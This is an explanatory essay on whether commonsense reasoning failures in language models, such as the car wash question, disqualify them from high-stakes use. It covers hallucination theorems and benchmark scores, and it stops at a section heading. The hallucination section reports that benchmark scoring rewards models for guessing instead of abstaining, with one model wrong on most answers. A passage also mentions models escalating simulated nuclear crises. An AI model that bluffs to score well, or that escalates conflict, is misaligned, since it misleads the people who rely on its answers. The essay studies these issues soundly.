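# Do commonsense reasoning failures rule out language models for high-stakes use, and how could one tell?

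## The two arguments and the question that divides them

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they sometimes fail questions that most people find easy. Some researchers conclude that nobody should rely on them where a mistake could kill or ruin someone. Others reply that people make mistakes too, and that the decision should depend on how often each does. The dispute involves two questions that are easily confused. One is whether the failures follow from the way the models work, and the other is whether the failures make the models unacceptable for high-stakes use.

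The best-known recent example, which spread across social media in February 2026, is the question of whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

The right answer is to drive, because the car must be at the car wash to be cleaned and is presumably at home, 50 metres away. Li and colleagues call an unstated, deciding fact like the need to bring the car a hidden constraint. The distance, the only figure in the question, does not affect the answer, though it would decide the matter if the errand were to buy a gift card. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistaken advice to walk to "salience bias", in which the stated figure pulls the reply towards advice about short trips and away from the need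 to bring the car. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich found that only five models were right ten times out of ten, but people also made mistakes, with just 71.5% of 10,000 choosing to drive.

Commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, space, time and people that most adults draw without special knowledge. Researchers emphasize different aspects of it. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, emphasizes the ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations, which draws on rich background knowledge of the physical and social world. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, emphasize the ability to use ordinary, experiential knowledge to achieve practical goals, which a system may lack even if it can recite a million everyday facts. On their definition, a model's ability to state,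 when asked, that a car wash needs a car counts for little unless that fact changes the model's advice.

A use is high-stakes if a single error can cause serious or irreversible harm, as in medicine, law or the control of vehicles. A failure rate is the share of cases in a stated population on which a system fails. The population must be stated because a rate measured on one population may not hold for another. A model that fails on half of a set of trick questions might fail on one in a thousand of a clinic's ordinary requests, or it might do worse in the clinic than on the trick questions.

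One of the earliest papers in artificial intelligence was "Programs with Common Sense", written in 1958 by John McCarthy, who coined the field's name. Researchers who followed this approach wrote everyday knowledge down as explicit rules, such as that people who die stay dead, and had programs derive the consequences. The largest result is Cyc, a collection of millions of such items that Doug Lenat and others began in the 1980s. Brachman and Levesque conclude that this work never produced a system with robust common sense. In 2012 researchers proposed a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. If city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, "they" are the councilmen; change "feared" to "advocated" and "they" become the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the designers expected that only a system with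 commonsense reasoning could succeed. Language models then succeeded by using statistics about which words go together. Leora Morgenstern, who helped construct such sentences, told Communications of the ACM that the original expectation had been wrong. She granted that the statistics capture some commonsense knowledge, but held that the systems plainly lacked common sense. Passing the test had not settled whether a system has common sense, and in the same article Ernest Davis of New York University doubted that the field had any good measures of it.

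### The case against deployment

Critics seldom write out every step from odd mistakes to a ban on crucial tasks. As premises, the argument runs:

1. Language models lack common sense.
2. Because they lack it, they fail in places where people do not expect failure.
3. Nobody can guard against failures that nobody expects.
4. Crucial tasks need guards against failure.

It follows that nobody should give crucial tasks to language models.

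Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, two computer scientists who have worked on the representation of knowledge since the early 1980s, come closest to stating the conclusion in this form. They write that "no system that purports to be autonomous should be deployed without common sense". Their reason is that a system with expert skill is brittle. It performs well inside its field but fails just outside it, with nothing to fall back on. One example from their book *Machines like Us*, as summarised by Penguin Random House, is a self-driving car at a stuck traffic light. A human driver would soon work out what had happened and find a way round, but the car's skill at keeping its lane doesn't help it do this. Their argument also relies heavily on predictability. In TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022), Brachman says that people "are generally predictable to a certain degree",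 and that this allows others to trust them.

Their position concerns systems that act on their own, so it does not obviously forbid a model whose every recommendation a doctor reviews. It also does not cover closed worlds. If a system meets only chessboards and has only to win, they write, "common sense really adds nothing to the mix". They formed this view before the current chat assistants existed. In a later TechTarget interview, *The need for common sense in AI systems*, they were cautiously excited about language models, but Brachman held to the condition.

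Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis told InfoQ that "AI programs of all kinds need to have basic common sense." Their main evidence is that models keep making commonsense mistakes. In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, they concede that newer models no longer make the particular errors they had catalogued in GPT-3 (2020), but they list new ones, such as one model's answer that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth. "Any one example can be fixed, but examples keep rolling in," they write. In *Code Red for Humanity?*, Marcus (2026) calls generative AI "NOT remotely reliable enough to make life or death decisions". That essay is about weapons, and its evidence is that models invent facts and that they escalated simulated nuclear crises. This supports the judgement that present systems are unreliable, but it does not establish that missing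 common sense is the cause.

Choi supplies the premise about unexpected failure but does not conclude that language models are unfit for crucial work. Choi (2023), in *Common Sense*, calls the largest models brittle, with errors that are "often nonsensical and even counterintuitive". Morrison, in *Catalyzing Discovery*, describes one such error, in which leading systems failed to recognise that a cyclist's tyres are safe when the cyclist crosses a bridge suspended over nails and broken glass. For Choi, the danger is that users trust a model more with each success. When a user really starts to trust a model, she said on a 2023 podcast, in a remark collected by Antoine Buteau, "it might betray you with unexpected failures". Much of her research tries to supply what the models lack by training them on collections of everyday knowledge.

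In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review of June 2026, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offers a reason why the failures are so hard to predict. A person's skill at one task is a fair guide to their skill at similar tasks, so we can assume that a colleague who can do calculus can also add. Job interviews and examinations rely on this kind of inference, but Mitchell argues that it does not hold for language models. If she is right, a supervisor who sees a model do something difficult learns much less about whether it can do easier things than they would from seeing a person do the same task.

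The weakest step is the claim that nobody can guard against the unexpected. Engineers do so routinely. A fuse breaks the circuit whatever caused the surge, and a maximum dose on an infusion pump prevents an overdose whether the nurse or the program made the error. Because such guards act on outcomes, their designers don't need to know the causes, but they do need a list of bad outcomes drawn up in advance and some way to recognise one in time. This is feasible for a drug dose but much harder for free-form advice, because the advice to walk 50 metres seems sensible to anyone who isn't already thinking about the car. The argument is therefore strong for open-ended tasks without an independent check and rather weak for narrow tasks with one.

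### The case for measuring and comparing

The reply does not have to deny that models lack common sense. Its premises are these:

1. The people who now do crucial tasks also fail, and some of their failures do serious harm.
2. Testers can measure a model's failure rate, developers can lower it, and both can compare it with the rate of whoever would otherwise do the task.
3. A system need not understand a task in order to be dependable at it.

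So where a model causes less harm than the alternative, refusing to use it costs more than using it, however strange its mistakes look.

The boldest recent version comes from medicine, in an essay JAMA published in August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Medical Economics lists its authors as Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five tasks: eliciting relevant information, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that having a human stand by to correct the AI's errors is likely to make the results worse. As eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes, Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal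 Khosla heads a health technology company. Their roles are a reason to examine the evidence closely, but they do not refute the argument.

The claim about human correctors means the essay cannot answer worries about unexpected failures by saying that a doctor will catch them. Its case then depends on the failure rate alone, and so on what the tests count as failure. On this point, the physician Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps, such as following a guideline, does not always mean better care, and that many of the studies behind such comparisons used simulated patients. The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion outright; its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". In the same week, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion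 paper that considered assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as examiners evaluate physicians. If the agency did so, comparison with people would become part of regulation.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared how often models and people invent facts. BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* reports that he suspected models do so less often, "but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". He offered no measurement and said that the answer depends on how one measures. His remark is useful mainly because it contains both sides' central claims, that models make fewer errors and that their errors are stranger.

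In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus answers the point that people fail too. He observes that computers and calculators were invented to be reliable where people are not, so human fallibility is a poor excuse for a machine. This is a fair complaint about ambition, but it seems to fail as an argument against deployment, because a hospital has to choose among the options it has, and a perfectly reliable diagnostician is not one of them. The calculator example also supports the other side, since nobody hesitates to rely on a calculator even though it understands nothing about numbers. Brachman and Levesque likewise concede, in their remark about the chessboard, that a system without common sense can be dependable in a closed world. The open question is how far that extends to tasks whose cases nobody can list.

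Both camps could accept Amodei's sentence and still disagree, because "unexpected" can describe either individual failures or how often they happen. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn next year but can say roughly how many will, because next year's houses resemble last year's. The case for measuring needs only this second kind of prediction, which would work for language models if a failure rate from one set of cases held for the next. Critics doubt that it does. They can also point out that a surprising error may do more harm than an ordinary one, because supervisors look for the mistakes human colleagues usually make and don't think to check whether the car is coming along. Whether a measured rate carries over to new cases depends in large part on what kind of failure the model has.

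### Principled and incidental failures

A principled failure follows from how developers build or train models, so it recurs in new forms after each repair. An incidental failure comes from a gap in data, training or prompting, and ordinary improvement removes it permanently. Marcus and Davis read the commonsense errors as principled, and some developers take a similar view. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, calling the models' tendency to generalise much worse than people "a very fundamental thing."

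Two researchers at IBM lean the other way. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, which means they answer without first working through the problem in text. His colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that a determined questioner can get a wrong answer from a person too.

The two readings make different predictions, and those are what evidence can test.

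| What to look at | If the failure is principled | If the failure is incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on fresh questions as models improve | They level off above the human rate | They fall to the human rate or below it |
| A repair | It cures the cases it was aimed at and leaves related ones | It carries over to related cases |
| The knowledge the question needs | The model has it but leaves it unused, in one new setting after another | The model lacks it, or one change in prompting brings it into use everywhere |
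| The pattern of failures | It follows a known feature of training, such as the pull of the most common answer | It follows scattered gaps, with no common thread |

Testing these predictions requires fresh questions, because famous ones stop being informative. Danilevsky says that models no longer fail the car wash question because they have learned it from the internet, and both readings predict that. Models' scores have to be compared with the measured human rate, since people do not score 100% either. It also takes time to tell a levelling-off from slow progress.

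Knowledge that a model has but fails to use is the most ambiguous sign. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car wash question to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times under each of several instructions. With no instructions, it was never right. Telling it where the car was parked, along with other details about the user, raised the score to 30%. Instructing it to set out the situation and the task before answering raised the score to 85%, without supplying any fact about the car. The model evidently had the knowledge but did not use it when given only the question, which suggests an incidental failure that is easy to fix. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), supports the principled reading instead. With the same instruction alone, a newer model scored 100 out of 100, but it scored between 0 and 30% when the instruction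 was placed inside two longer prompts of the sort that companies use in products. On the principled reading, we would expect a fix to depend this much on the rest of the prompt. Both studies used a single question and one model each, so they illustrate what the evidence would look like more than they settle the question.

Whether a failure is "principled" also depends on the model's design. If Hay is right and the errors largely disappear once a model works through the problem first, the failure may be limited to models that answer at once rather than common to all language models. Even the critics do not claim that machines can never have common sense. Marcus and Davis fault the present approach and think common sense may take "wholesale revisions in how AI is approached".

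### Why a principled failure need not be a fatal one

It is tempting to suppose that principled failures rule a system out and incidental ones do not. Neither half holds.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Seven discs take at least 127 moves and eight take 255. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that a Claude model solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80% of the time and with eight almost never, as Marcus relates in Communications of the ACM, although a beginner in computer science can write a program that solves it every time. Even if, as Marcus supposes, this reflects something basic about how language models work and they will always fail on longer puzzles, the failure is simple to contain. The user can give the puzzle to the short program instead,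 or have a second program check each move against the two rules and reject any sequence that breaks one. The model still has the weakness, but its wrong answers don't reach anyone. This is possible because the task has an exact test of correctness that is independent of the model, which many crucial tasks lack.

The opposite case involves a robotaxi rather than a language model. In 2023, a few months after California regulators approved Cruise to operate in San Francisco, another car struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian roughly 20 feet, TechTarget reports, because it failed to recognise that someone was still caught in its wheels. Cruise recalled its entire fleet. TechTarget cites the accident in support of Brachman and Levesque's view that such systems need common sense. On that view the failure would be principled,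 but it could equally have been a gap in the software's handling of collisions. If one update made the cars stay put whenever a person might be underneath, and the fault never returned in any form, the failure was incidental by definition, even though the pedestrian's injuries would have been the same either way.

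## Theoretical arguments that some errors are built in

A proof that language models must make certain mistakes would show that those mistakes are principled, without anyone having to wait and see whether repairs last. Several researchers have published proofs of roughly this kind, mostly about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. The car wash error involves no invented fact, so proofs about hallucinations may not cover it.

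Most of the arguments start from how developers train the models. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability, and repeats this over a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant using example answers, human ratings and problems whose solutions a program can check.

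### Facts that appear only once

A model can predict text well and still write falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that composes whole sentences of this sort will nearly always be wrong, because vastly more of them are false than true.

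Their proof quantifies this, starting from an old estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good of how much a sample has missed. Suppose ten reports of lunches cover five facts, of which two appear three times each, one appears twice, and two appear once. If one report is removed at random, its fact is lost altogether only if it was one of the two unrepeated reports, so the chance of losing a fact is 2 in 10. That is also a fair estimate of the chance that an eleventh report will contain something new.

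Calibration comes in next. Here it means that the probabilities a model gives to statements match how often such statements turn up in real text. If 20% of new reports state facts that the training data lacks, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. But it has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. So close to 20% of what it writes about lunches will be false, even if every report in the training data was true. With the error terms included, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

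hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √(number of documents)

Suppose that 200,000 of a million reports each state a fact that no other report repeats, and that there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would produce falsehoods at least 19% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.15, that minimum falls to about 4%.

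Kalai and Vempala's proof applies only to arbitrary facts, meaning those that nobody could work out from the other facts. What someone had for lunch is usually a fact of this kind. Most commonsense conclusions, however, can be worked out. For example, a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, and a great many texts imply this even if few state it. Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger. If their analysis is right, commonsense errors need some other explanation.

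They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training reduces hallucinations but makes models somewhat less calibrated. A system can also look facts up in a database instead of generating them from what it learned in training.

### Judging answers and producing them

A later paper extends the reasoning to errors of any kind, so it comes closer to common sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, compare producing a valid answer with recognising one. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from real text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as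 the number of valid responses, and δ as a measure of miscalibration, they prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. If it accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid responses, a good deal of real text is in the group of responses it gives low probabilities. A calibrated model gives that group about the right total probability. Valid responses can account for at most V/E of that total, since each has a probability of 1/E or less, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test supplies only half of the judging score.

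A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. A model that misjudges a quarter of the items on such a test must then get at least 49% of its written answers wrong, minus δ.

The inequality's implications for common sense depend on why a model misjudges. With birthdays, the cause is missing information. In other cases the information is available, but that type of model cannot use it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, the standard language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "his mind" or "her mind", because the deciding pronoun is too far back. On a pair of sentences that differ only in that pronoun, it must be wrong at least half the time. This error is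 built into trigram models, but models that use more of the preceding text do not have it.

Letter counting is a similar case. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to work through problems in text before answering, spelled the word out and reliably gave the correct answer, one. The paper suggests that V3 had trouble partly because language models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. An error can thus be built into one type of model and disappear in the next, which weakens the inference from "this model must fail" to "language models must fail".

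According to the second half of the paper, falsehoods survive post-training in large part because of how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so developers who tune their models for high scores end up with models that guess. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would do better to abstain, because answering would lose it 0.6 points on average.

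*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, compares two models on a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

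In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI concludes from this work that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. This is a sound reply to the theorems, but it helps less with commonsense errors, because abstaining requires some sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On factual questions, it reduced the number of correct answers as well as errors. But the model that Jo tested on the plain car wash question was wrong every time, and a model that recommends walking both times would pass the check. Experiments are needed to show whether confidence scores can pick out such cases.

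### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion. They adapt a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a table with a row for every language model, at every stage of its training, and a column for every possible question. Each cell holds the model's answer. Now define the "correct" answer to each question so that it differs from the entry on the diagonal:

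| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on, however long the list is. A variant of the proof makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. It defines the correct answer to question 2, for example, as some string of text that none of models 0, 1 and 2 gave, and does the same for each later question. The proof assumes only that the models are computer programs that always give an answer, so it applies however they were built or trained.

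This generality also weakens the argument. The proof defines the correct answers as whatever the models did not answer, and nobody has shown that questions about cars, drugs or contracts have answers of that sort. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list real problems that are too hard for any existing model. One is to write out every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles each time the length grows by one letter, so the task soon exceeds the capacity of any model or person. Commonsense questions are not hard in this way.

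The proof also does not establish how often a model will make errors. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but fewer than one user in a million will see one.

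Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of error can be as small as anyone likes. Their proof uses a program that memorises every short question along with an acceptable answer. They acknowledge that this is impractical, since an alphabet of 27 characters allows about 4 × 10^28 different strings of 20 characters. The result should therefore give a hospital little comfort. But it is compatible with the diagonal argument, which shouldn't cause much alarm either, because errors that are "inevitable" in this sense may be common or rare.

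Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". They call this a direct corollary, but it seems to need the further premise that a system which must err somewhere is unfit for such work. That premise would also rule out every other computer program that has to answer open-ended questions, and probably all human doctors.

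Xu and colleagues hold that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult databases, calculators and other tools, because it then has information beyond its training examples. Strictly, a model and a calculator together are still a computer program, so one could draw up a new table for the pair. The exception holds only where the tool supplies the right answers. Tools do this for arithmetic and often for drug doses, but no such tool exists for the whole of common sense.

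A limit remains even when the program may abstain. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, lets a program answer yes, answer no or abstain. A program that always abstains is never wrong, so the question is how much a program can answer without error. Imamura's example uses two sets of statements: those that a sufficiently rich system of arithmetic can prove, and those that it can refute. No program that always gives one of the three responses can answer yes to every statement in the first set and no to every statement in the second, even if it may abstain on everything else. It must either make errors or abstain on some questions that have answers. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of actual error rates.

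### The pull of the probable answer

None of these theorems predicts which easy questions a model will get wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" is the technical name for next-word prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) offer a hypothesis that does, supported by experiments rather than a proof. They reason that a system shaped by one task will carry traces of it into others, much as human backs ache because they evolved for life on four legs. If training rewards a model for predicting probable text, its answers should be more accurate when the right answer is itself probable text, even for tasks in which probability is irrelevant.

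A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical and the hidden message can be anything, so ciphers are a clean test of whether a model's accuracy depends on how likely the message is. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its errors look like fluent guesses. For example, it decoded a message that read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

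Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. Shifting letters by 13 places appears over 100 times more often online than shifting them by 12, and GPT-4 was much more accurate with the 13-place shift. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, explain that internet forums use this shift to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers. Because the rarer shift is no more complicated, the difference in accuracy probably comes from familiarity.

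Those scores come from older models, and newer ones reason before they answer, which might fix the problem. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Both figures were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was at least as wide.

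The disadvantage on rare tasks shrank much more. When o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letter of each word, it scored 99.9%, against 100% for first letters. A difference reappeared on harder tests. When every word in a list began with the letter i, the model sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also wrote far more reasoning text for some rare tasks, even when it got them right. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning mitigates the effect but might not fully overcome it. They suggest handing such work to ordinary program code, which would decode any shift cipher perfectly.

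This fits the car wash error better than the other theoretical work does. Advice to walk a short distance is very probable text, so a model that favours probable text would produce it unless something in the question outweighed that tendency. The fit is only suggestive, since the experiments used ciphers, word lists and simple sums. The work still gives the principled reading a definite prediction, that commonsense errors should cluster where the right answer is an unusual thing to write. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so the size of the effect in current models remains to be measured.

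### Unfamiliar cases and unstated facts

Gary Marcus has long made a broader version of this argument. He holds that neural networks, which include language models, do well on cases that resemble their training examples but become unreliable on outliers, meaning cases unlike anything in the training data. Everyday life never stops producing outliers, so on this view no amount of data will cover them all. If he is right, a failure rate measured on familiar cases would not carry over to the unfamiliar ones that come up in deployment.

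Researchers at the AI companies accept part of this. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, among the causes of error. But they think a poor model explains the letter-counting errors better, since reasoning models count correctly. The gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad also count against the simple version of Marcus's argument, because the problems there are new each year. Marcus can answer that a new Olympiad problem still resembles old ones in the ways that matter. He may be right, but unless someone defines resemblance in advance, any result can be explained afterwards by calling failures outliers and successes familiar cases. McCoy's group avoided this by estimating beforehand how common each task and answer was. This is hard to do for a question like the car wash one, in which every element is ordinary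 and only the combination is rare.

The oldest argument comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The original problem was how a program that reasons from explicit rules can keep track of everything an action leaves unchanged, without a separate rule for each item. Philosophers widened it into the question of how any reasoner decides which unstated facts matter.

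Daniel Dennett illustrated the frame problem with a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot to work out all the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about the turning of the wagon's wheels when the bomb goes off. A third robot, told to ignore whatever is irrelevant, is still listing things to ignore when its time runs out. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), Jerry Fodor thought the problem was a deep barrier to general cognition, while Murray Shanahan worked on solving the narrower version in formal logic.

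The car wash question is an example of a closely related problem, the qualification problem, which is the difficulty of listing every precondition of an action. *ProRAC* (2025) presents a method for having language models reason about sequences of actions, and attributes the remaining errors to these same classical problems.

The best reply is that the frame problem was a problem for programs that search through lists of rules, whereas a language model has learned from billions of sentences what people tend to treat as relevant. This usually works remarkably well. When it fails, reasoning first can help, as it did when Jo had a model set out the situation and the task before answering the car wash question. The reply is incomplete, because people rarely write down what is obvious to them, and a model that reasons at length still has to bring up the car at some point. But the frame problem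 shows only that picking out the relevant facts is hard, not that machines cannot do it, and more than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's comparison also missed the relevant fact.

### Sorting failures into fundamental and other kinds

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on such errors and sorts them into three groups. Fundamental failures are usually "intrinsic to LLM architectures" and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations are confined to a domain where people would expect a model to be competent. Robustness issues are cases where a model seems to do well but changes its answer when someone slightly rewords the question.

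They class weak "inhibitory control" as a fundamental failure. In psychology, the term means the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for another. The advice to walk would fit well there. They class errors about what other people believe as application-specific limitations, and report that newer models pass many of the standard tests for these errors but can still fail when the wording changes.

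Researchers can test whether a failure is widespread by trying many tasks, and whether it is a robustness issue by rewording the questions. Testing whether it is intrinsic to the architecture is harder. A proper test would train two designs on the same data and check whether the failure depends on the design. The survey cites one claim precise enough to test this way, that models favour information according to its position partly because each word can draw only on the words before it. If so, a design without that restriction should show less of the bias.

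But most of the survey's explanations mix architecture with other causes. It attributes human-like biases to the design of the models, to biased training text and to the biased people who rate answers in post-training. Developers can change the last two without changing the architecture. A failure could therefore be fundamental in the survey's sense and still disappear permanently after better training, which would make it incidental. The groups also overlap, since Song and colleagues describe many fundamental failures as robustness issues too. More usefully, they observe that biases which developers have reduced in one context often re-emerge in another. A principled failure would show this pattern, and repeated testing can confirm or refute it.

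Theoretical arguments can show that some error will remain in any system that has to answer everything, but not how much. Kalai and Vempala's formula is the only one here that gives a rate from a simple count, and that rate applies to models straight out of pretraining, on facts that nobody could infer. Theory also can't predict where the errors that matter in a clinic or a courtroom will occur. McCoy's group can say that improbable answers are riskier than probable ones, but not which future cases will call for an improbable answer. The proofs also don't measure severity. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift, but their theorem counts each as one error.

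## Scores on questions that people find easy, and whether repairs last

Theory gives no usable failure rates, so researchers measure them. They write benchmarks, here sets of questions that most people should find easy, and test many models on them. By repeating the tests over several generations of models, researchers can see whether errors fall to the human rate and whether repairs carry over to related questions.

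The way a tester builds a benchmark affects what its scores mean. A question that every model answers correctly cannot separate good models from bad ones, so testers often try out candidate questions on current models and keep those that some model gets wrong. Multiple-choice answers can be marked mechanically but reward lucky guesses, while free answers need a judge, which is often another language model. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it may answer the same question differently each time, so testers run each question several times. They report accuracy, the share of all runs that are right, and sometimes also the share of questions that the model gets right every time. The second figure can be much lower. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each run will get ten runs in a row right only 35% of the time.

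### The rise in scores on SimpleBench

SimpleBench has tested models since 2024 with questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the procedure in *SimpleBench*. The model answers 213 questions with six options each, and a standard prompt tells it to think step by step and pick the most realistic answer. Its score is its average accuracy over five runs through the questions.

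Random guessing would score about 17%. In the leaderboard of November 2025, one version of GPT-4o had 17.8% and the smaller GPT-4o mini had 10.7%. A score below the level of guessing suggests that the wrong options actively attracted the model, as one would expect of questions written to mislead. Later models did far better:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
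| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | Nine people | 83.7% |

A newsletter by Doroshenko reported the change of leader in June 2026. The September scores come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's description of the leaderboard on 8 September. The introduction to SimpleBench is out of date because it centers on Claude Fable's score of 81.9%, from a time when people still outscored every tested model.

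Scores did not rise with every new version. In November 2025 GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, below the 56.7% of its predecessor, GPT-5, and the full release of o1 scored slightly below its preview. An organisation that tests one version and then installs the next may therefore get more commonsense errors than it measured.

The best model's error rate fell from 58% to 13% over two years. Errors on this benchmark therefore did not level off above the human rate, which counts against the principled reading. But the human rate is poorly known. According to Tabbit, nine people each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the true average score for such people could be anywhere from about 79% to 88%, and differences among the nine individuals widen the range further. Every record from Gemini 3.1 Pro onwards falls within that range. It seems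 fair to say that models have reached the human level on SimpleBench, but nobody can say in which month they did so or whether they have passed it.

The small sample also makes faulty questions hard to detect. There were 225 human answers to 213 questions, or about one per question on average. If one person's answer is marked wrong, that isn't enough to show that the question is ambiguous or its official answer is incorrect. Some of the remaining model and human errors may therefore be errors in the benchmark.

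### The car wash test and BrainBench

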